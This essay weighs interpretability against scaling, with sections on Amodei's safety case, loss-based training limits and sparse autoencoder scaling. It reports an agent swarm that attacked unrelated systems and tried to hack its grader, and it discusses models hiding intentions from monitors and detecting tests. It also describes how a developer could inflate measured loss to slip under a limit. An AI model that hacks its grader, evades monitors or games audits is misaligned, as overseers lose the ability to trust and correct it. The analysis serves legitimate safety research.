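H3 and Mamba suggest a reply. Their designers found something that the existing design could not learn, changed the design so that it could, and left the rest to training. They did not write any knowledge of language into the network. Sutton recommends general methods that improve with computation, and diagnosis may be a good way to find them. The bitter lesson is therefore a stronger objection to hand-built mechanisms than to interpretability as a whole. It is also an objection to premise 4, because if it is right, methods that make good use of more compute will keep outperforming others.

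### Other ways to spend the money

Even if every example above is a success, diminishing returns are an equally good reason to pursue alternatives to interpretability, such as making trial and error cheaper. In the example of the lab with 200 ideas, interpretability raised the chance of success from 19 to 76 percent. If experiments instead cost a tenth as much, the lab could test all 200 ideas and be certain to find the two that work, without understanding why they work.

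Trial and error also has a better record of improving models than interpretability does. Simon and colleagues say that it produced most of today's training methods. Better data and training recipes made small training runs about 15 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025. AI agents that write code and run experiments are now reducing the work that trial and error requires of researchers.

A defender of interpretability can answer that the agents don't make compute cheaper, and that testing an idea at the scale of the largest models takes a great deal of it, so ruling out bad ideas in advance is most valuable there. This is a good point, but it depends on insights from small models holding in large ones. Fu and colleagues' main comparison was at 125 million parameters, and Chen and colleagues retrained models of up to 160 million, so their conclusions have to hold across the same increase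 in scale as the results of any other small experiment.

Another reply is that research costs little compared with training. Suppose a lab plans a $1 billion training run, and a $10 million project might make it 10 percent more efficient. Success would save about $91 million, so the project is worth funding if its chance of success is above 11 percent. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the size of the training budget, not the shape of the loss curve, and it applies equally to a $10 million project on data or optimizers. To choose interpretability over those, the lab would need some idea of how likely each is to succeed.

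A fair comparison would give two teams the same total budget, including the cost of research, and let only one use interpretability tools. Both would train models at several levels of compute to show whether any advantage came from the coefficient or the exponent of the scaling law. None of the examples here includes that comparison.

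## Whether the safety case for interpretability depends on diminishing returns

The remaining version of premise 5 concerns safety, so it doesn't require interpretability to improve any model. Amodei makes the case for it in "The Urgency of Interpretability", which came out in April 2025. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers set the conditions under which a network trains, but they don't design the mechanisms that come out of it. They therefore can't rule out harmful behavior in advance.
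2. Training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, and behavioral tests may not reveal it.
3. Interpretability will probably become a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.
4. AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027.
5. Interpretability is therefore in a race with model intelligence, and companies, researchers and governments should help it win.

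None of the steps in this argument is a claim that returns to scaling are diminishing, and step 4 comes close to the opposite claim. Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035, so on these dates the scan would arrive three to nine years after the models it is meant to check. Amodei hoped to close part of the gap with export controls on chips, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two to use for interpretability. Anthropic also set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

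There was still little evidence that such a scan could work. In one exercise at Anthropic, a red team deliberately gave a model a fault, and several blue teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. To measure how much the tools helped, Anthropic would have to compare teams that had them with equally skilled teams that did not.

### More time or more need

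Diminishing returns affect this argument only through the date in step 4. OpenAI's loss figures give a rough idea of how much that date could move. OpenAI's best unreleased model has a loss of 0.732, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.70 to 0.68. The table shows how soon the loss could fall to that range at the two rates that Cotra and Denain measured.

| Rate at which the loss falls | Time from 0.732 to 0.70 | Time from 0.732 to 0.68 |
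|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year, as in 2022–2025 | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.156 a year, as in 2026 | 2.5 months | 4 months |

A return to the slow rate would give interpretability researchers another year or two. Even then, models would reach this range before 2030, the earliest date Amodei gives for the scan. These straight-line projections leave out reinforcement learning, which could produce the same abilities sooner.

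A slowdown also wouldn't remove the need for interpretability research, because existing models can already do harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the grader that scored its performance. If all scaling had stopped that day, developers would still have needed to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

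Faster progress makes interpretability more urgent, but it doesn't always make the research a better investment. Suppose extra funding would make a reliable scan available in 2031 instead of 2032. The funding changes the outcome only if dangerous models arrive between those dates. If they arrive in 2027, the scan is too late even with the funding, and if they arrive in 2040, it is ready in time without it. Very fast progress can therefore weaken the case for research that takes ten years and strengthen the case for cruder tools that will be ready next year.

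Amodei answers that the race is not all-or-nothing, because every advance in interpretability makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. This is a good answer as long as partial tools catch some of the important faults.

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that faster safety research would not be enough and that companies must also slow the improvement of their models. A pause in 2023 would have achieved little, in Amodei's view, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Doing safety research on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei thinks current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. If this is right, a plateau in scaling would also help interpretability researchers more now than it would have in 2023.

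In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names three things that determine whether developers lose control of a model: how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. On that view, a modest plateau would help but be far too short.

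There is little sign that diminishing returns will provide even a modest one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times at Anthropic, and found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This finding is about research at one company rather than a loss curve, but research progress of this kind sets the date in step 4.

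### Holding the loss at a limit

If scaling won't slow down by itself, developers could agree to slow it. Pachocki proposes that they commit to common limits, defined by perplexity and other measurements. No company would train past a limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Pachocki expects the main current forms of alignment auditing to degrade further as the loss falls, and models to detect tests more often.

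Interpretability is an obvious candidate for the successor because it doesn't rely on what a model writes, though the proposal leaves the method open. Pachocki writes in a companion essay, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

This reverses the argument from diminishing returns, in which developers turn to interpretability because the loss has stopped falling. Here, they would stop lowering the loss because they don't understand their models well enough.

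Kaplan welcomes the idea and agrees that the loss is an excellent research tool, but objects to basing a limit on it. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives three reasons. The loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. A company could also easily make its loss look worse. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practice tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

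Besides the loss, Kaplan would therefore track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring matters for interpretability because developers would have a stronger reason to inspect a model's internal states if it could hide its intentions from a monitor that reads text.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, examined a simple version of the limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They note that a highly capable model could have infinite loss if it gave every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

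A less obvious version of the trick would use small probabilities instead of zero. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and a developer makes the model give each of them a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Each of these tokens then has a loss of 115 nats, which adds 0.115 to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.66 would have a measured loss of nearly 0.78 and pass a test that requires a loss above 0.70. An auditor would probably notice the missing Zs, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler tricks. They also expect some honest disagreement about what counts as cheating, for example when a company starts training on something other than next-token prediction. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the developer has hidden.

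Even if no company cheats, differences between their tokenizers make the limit harder to apply. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its models have a lower loss per token and would seem closer to any fixed limit. Several people at OpenAI replied that this is easy to adjust for. Dividing a model's total loss by the number of bytes of text instead of tokens would correct most of the difference, provided that everyone used the same test text.

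A harder problem arises when the limit ends. Until then, researchers would keep finding better training methods that they couldn't yet use in a frontier model, a buildup that Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Suppose the limit is 0.70, the floor is 0.50, and the scaling exponent is the 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla fit. If algorithms become three times as efficient during a one-year pause, a developer could go from 0.70 to 0.664 in one run, with no extra hardware. A scan that researchers had tested only on models at 0.70 would immediately have to work on a considerably stronger one.

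Larsen and colleagues think the pause would still be worthwhile unless the later burst of progress did more harm than the extra time did good. They would prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well. They also warn that reinforcement learning may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and doubts that anyone will find out soon. This problem matters more for interpretability. The proposal needs a test that a dangerous model would fail, so its success depends on the same research it would give people time to do.

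### The worry that interpretability speeds up AI

Some safety researchers worry that interpretability will fail to keep up with capabilities because developers can use knowledge of how a network works to build stronger networks. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that the question has no general answer, and suggested that researchers at first share work with a high potential for improving capabilities only with a small trusted group. The worry has some basis, since the H3 and Mamba architectures drew on research about induction heads.

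If effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, as estimated earlier, a discovery that makes training m times as efficient brings every later model forward by ln(m)/ln(15) years, provided all developers adopt it. That is 0.035 years, or 13 days, for a 10 percent gain in efficiency, and about three months for a doubling. An interpretability project that made training 10 percent more efficient but brought a reliable scan forward by two months would still bring the scan forward by more than the models.

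That reply fails if the discovery raises the exponent of the scaling law, but no interpretability result has done that yet. The gains from interpretability have been small so far, which makes it less dangerous but also less useful to developers who want better models. Someone who expects interpretability to transform AI development, as Goodfire does, should take the worry much more seriously.

Commercial use may also bring more money into the field. Amodei says that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a business advantage, especially where customers need explanations for decisions, as in mortgage lending, where the law can require an explanation that an opaque model cannot provide. He encourages competitors who do not want Anthropic to gain this advantage to invest more in interpretability themselves. Such work could improve the tools without making the models stronger, though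 the features that explain a loan decision may have little to do with those that would reveal deception.

### Human judgments of larger vision models

A scan that works on today's models has limited value if it stops working on larger ones. An early test of this, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), compared nine image-classifying networks by asking people to work out what individual units responded to. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images should activate it more. If a unit responds to something recognizable, such as wheels, people choose correctly much more often than chance.

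More than 120,000 responses showed that larger models and larger training datasets did not make networks easier to interpret. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and some seemed harder.

This is good evidence that scale doesn't automatically make a network's units clearer to people. But the study tested single units in vision models, and superposition is a reason to expect single units to be confusing. A method that looks for combinations of units might do better.

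### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. Suppose that the larger network represents a token as a list x of d numbers. The autoencoder first turns x into a much longer list f, with n entries, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(W_e·x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

W_e and W_d are tables of adjustable numbers, and b_e and b_d are adjustable offsets. Each entry of f is called a latent, and each column of W_d is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. In a common version, training minimizes

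‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

The left term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the right term penalizes active latents so that the autoencoder uses as few as possible to reconstruct each activation. λ sets the strength of this second penalty. Researchers keep the directions at length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions very long.

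For example, an autoencoder with three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), can rebuild the activation x = (1.2, 1.6) perfectly as either 1.2 × A + 1.6 × B, with a penalty of 2.8λ, or 2 × C, with a penalty of 2λ. It therefore learns to use only C. If direction C appears whenever the text discusses music, a researcher can read its latent as a music feature, even though neither number in x stands for music by itself. Having three features in a two-dimensional space is a simple example of superposition.

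The method assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. When those assumptions fail, the autoencoder still produces latents, but they may not match anything the network uses.

### Power laws for autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have scaling laws of their own. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. Reconstruction error fell as a power law in the number of latents. With the same number of active latents per token, larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and their power law had a worse exponent.

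Diminishing returns therefore apply to explaining networks with sparse autoencoders as well as to training networks. Someone who gives up on scaling because its gains shrink has no good reason to expect better from sparse autoencoders, at least on this measure. If larger models need larger autoencoders, and the autoencoders' scaling exponent is worse for larger models, the resources needed to explain a model may grow faster than the model itself.

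Gao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue from there. The model's loss rose to roughly that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. With an exponent of 0.178, a tenth of the compute means a reducible loss 1.51 times as large. In the running example, the lab's new model lowered the loss from 2.000 to 1.933. An equally imperfect autoencoder would raise it back to 2.000. The reconstruction would therefore lose all the improvement from the last tenfold increase in compute, at least as measured by total loss.

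Diminishing returns matter to safety here because the small difference in loss between one generation of models and the next may reflect the abilities that people most need to understand. An autoencoder can reproduce most of a new model's activations and still leave out what is new about the model.

### Dark matter and curved features

Researchers call the part of the activations that autoencoders fail to reconstruct "dark matter". If it consisted only of rare features, researchers could gradually find them by training larger autoencoders. By Amodei's estimates, they have found at most 3 percent of features so far (30 million out of perhaps a billion), but they would know how to find more.

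In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) predicted about half of an autoencoder's error with a linear function of the original activation. The other half seemed to be different in kind. It contained fewer features that a larger autoencoder could learn, but it still caused a proportional share of the increase in loss when the researchers inserted the reconstruction into the model. Larger autoencoders also tended to have trouble reconstructing the same passages as smaller ones.

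Some features aren't single directions, which may cause trouble. A network might represent the days of the week as points around a circle, for example, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Researchers call such shapes feature manifolds. An autoencoder can approximate a circle with seven latents, or more accurately with 70, and each additional latent lowers the error without revealing a new feature.

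Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds*, worked out when this becomes a serious problem. The reasoning resembles the quantization model of scaling, which Michaud also helped develop. Let feature i occur with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and suppose that its error falls as n_i^(−b) when the autoencoder gives it n_i latents. The total error is

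the sum over i of i^(−(1+a)) × n_i^(−b)

At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the total. The benefit of one more latent must therefore be the same for every feature:

i^(−(1+a)) × n_i^(−b−1) = constant

n_i ∝ i^(−(1+a)/(1+b))

A feature gets no latents of its own if this formula gives it fewer than one. If a is larger than b, the most common features take a fixed share of all the latents however large the autoencoder is. The number of features it finds then grows only as n^((1+b)/(1+a)), where n is the total number of latents. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the exponent is 0.75, so an autoencoder with ten times as many latents finds 5.6 times as many features. If b is larger than a, the number of features grows in proportion to n.

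The error follows much the same smooth power law whether a larger autoencoder is finding new features or representing the old ones in finer detail, so the curve can't be used to tell which is happening. Michaud and colleagues discuss which case applies to real autoencoders but leave the question open. The difference matters greatly for a safety audit, because a tendency to deceive may be rare in the training text, and an autoencoder that uses its latents on common features could miss it at any practical size.

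### Models trained to be interpretable

The company Guide Labs avoids the search for features by deciding on many of them before training. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes Steerling-8B and smaller models of the same kind, which have a concept module between the main network and the layer that scores the next token. The company first labeled over a trillion tokens of training text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. During training, the module learns to split the network's final representation into three parts:

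h = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The known concepts come from the library, the model learns the discovered ones, and the residual is whatever remains. Because the final layer is linear, the score of every possible next token splits into the same three parts. If "Austin" has a score of 5.0, for example, 3.5 might come from known concepts such as Texas, 1.2 from discovered concepts and 0.3 from the residual. A researcher can also turn down a known concept and see how the scores change.

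Guide Labs trained families of these models across a thousandfold range of compute. Some predict one token after another, and others are diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. All four of the lab's measures improved with compute: how accurately the module detects known concepts, how well it keeps known and discovered concepts separate, how much of each prediction passes through concepts instead of the residual, and how closely the words a concept promotes match its human label.

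To find out why, the company fitted each measure m with a formula like Chinchilla's:

m = e ± (A_P/P^α + A_D/D^β)

Here P is the number of parameters, and e is the value that the measure approaches. Larger models were mainly better at detecting concepts and keeping them separate, while more text mainly improved the match with human labels. This formula explained 62 to 94 percent of the variation, compared with 49 to 75 percent for a law in compute alone, though some of that improvement may come from having five adjustable constants instead of three. Guide Labs also used the small models to forecast four measures for its 8-billion-parameter model. Three came out close to the forecast, and the fourth was better than forecast.

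These results contradict the claim that larger models must be harder to understand, at least for models of this kind. It is less clear how much performance they lose by being interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, finds "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty" and places this offset in the compute-optimal exponents. A small shift in the exponents for dividing compute between parameters and tokens could do little harm, but a smaller exponent for the loss would mean a penalty that grows with scale, even if the change in the exponent stayed fixed.

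The module accounts for 4 percent of the parameters in the 8-billion-parameter model and would fall below 1 percent at the largest scales. That model scored within about 10 percent of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't separate the effect of the module from the effect of less training. The matched comparisons between models with and without the module are better evidence of how much the module hurts performance. Predictions from the small models also matched the large model's loss only to within 0.11 nats. That margin is larger than the improvement the lab in the running example got from a tenfold increase in compute, so a modest penalty at larger scale could go unnoticed.

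Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these conclusions, and it designed both the models and the measures. The measures test the module that the company trained the network to use, not the earlier calculations that determine which concepts become active. Harmful planning could happen in those calculations while only innocent-looking concepts reach the last layer. The 33,000 known concepts may also be a tiny fraction of what a model represents, so a lot may depend on the discovered concepts, whose meanings nobody chose in advance.

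### Tools that don't need a full explanation

An auditor may not need the whole catalog. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) announced that their team was moving away from the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. They recommend starting from a concrete safety problem, choosing a task on which researchers can measure progress, and trying the simplest method first, with complicated techniques used only if they do better.

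One reason was the team's own experience earlier in 2025, when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests and found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations. Researchers show the network many harmful and harmless requests, then choose the weights that best separate the two groups. Fitting a probe takes little compute and doesn't require a list of the network's other features.

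This changes how the work grows with model size. Fully explaining a model with ten times as many features takes at least ten times as many latents, but detecting harmful requests still takes only one probe. Pragmatic tools are also more likely to be ready in time if progress is fast. Nanda and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers found internal directions related to the model treating a situation as a test, weakened them, and checked whether it still behaved well. This work addresses one of the problems that Pachocki expects to get worse, and it didn't require researchers to understand the rest of the network first.

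Simple tools provide only some of what Amodei hoped for. A probe can find only what researchers have thought to look for and have labeled examples of, and there are few confirmed examples of a model secretly pursuing its own goals. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds that a probe can reveal information in a network's activations without showing that the network uses it. For instance, a probe that recognizes descriptions of lying might respond when a model reads a detective story but not when the model itself lies.

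The error of a sparse autoencoder and the accuracy of a concept module do not measure how well auditors can find a dangerous fault. A more direct test, based on the exercise at Anthropic, would have red teams hide the same kinds of faults in models of several sizes and blue teams look for them with and without interpretability tools. If the tools' advantage stayed the same or grew with model size, developers could use a required detection rate as the milestone in a loss limit. If the advantage shrank, a tool's success at one limit would be a poor reason to train to the next.
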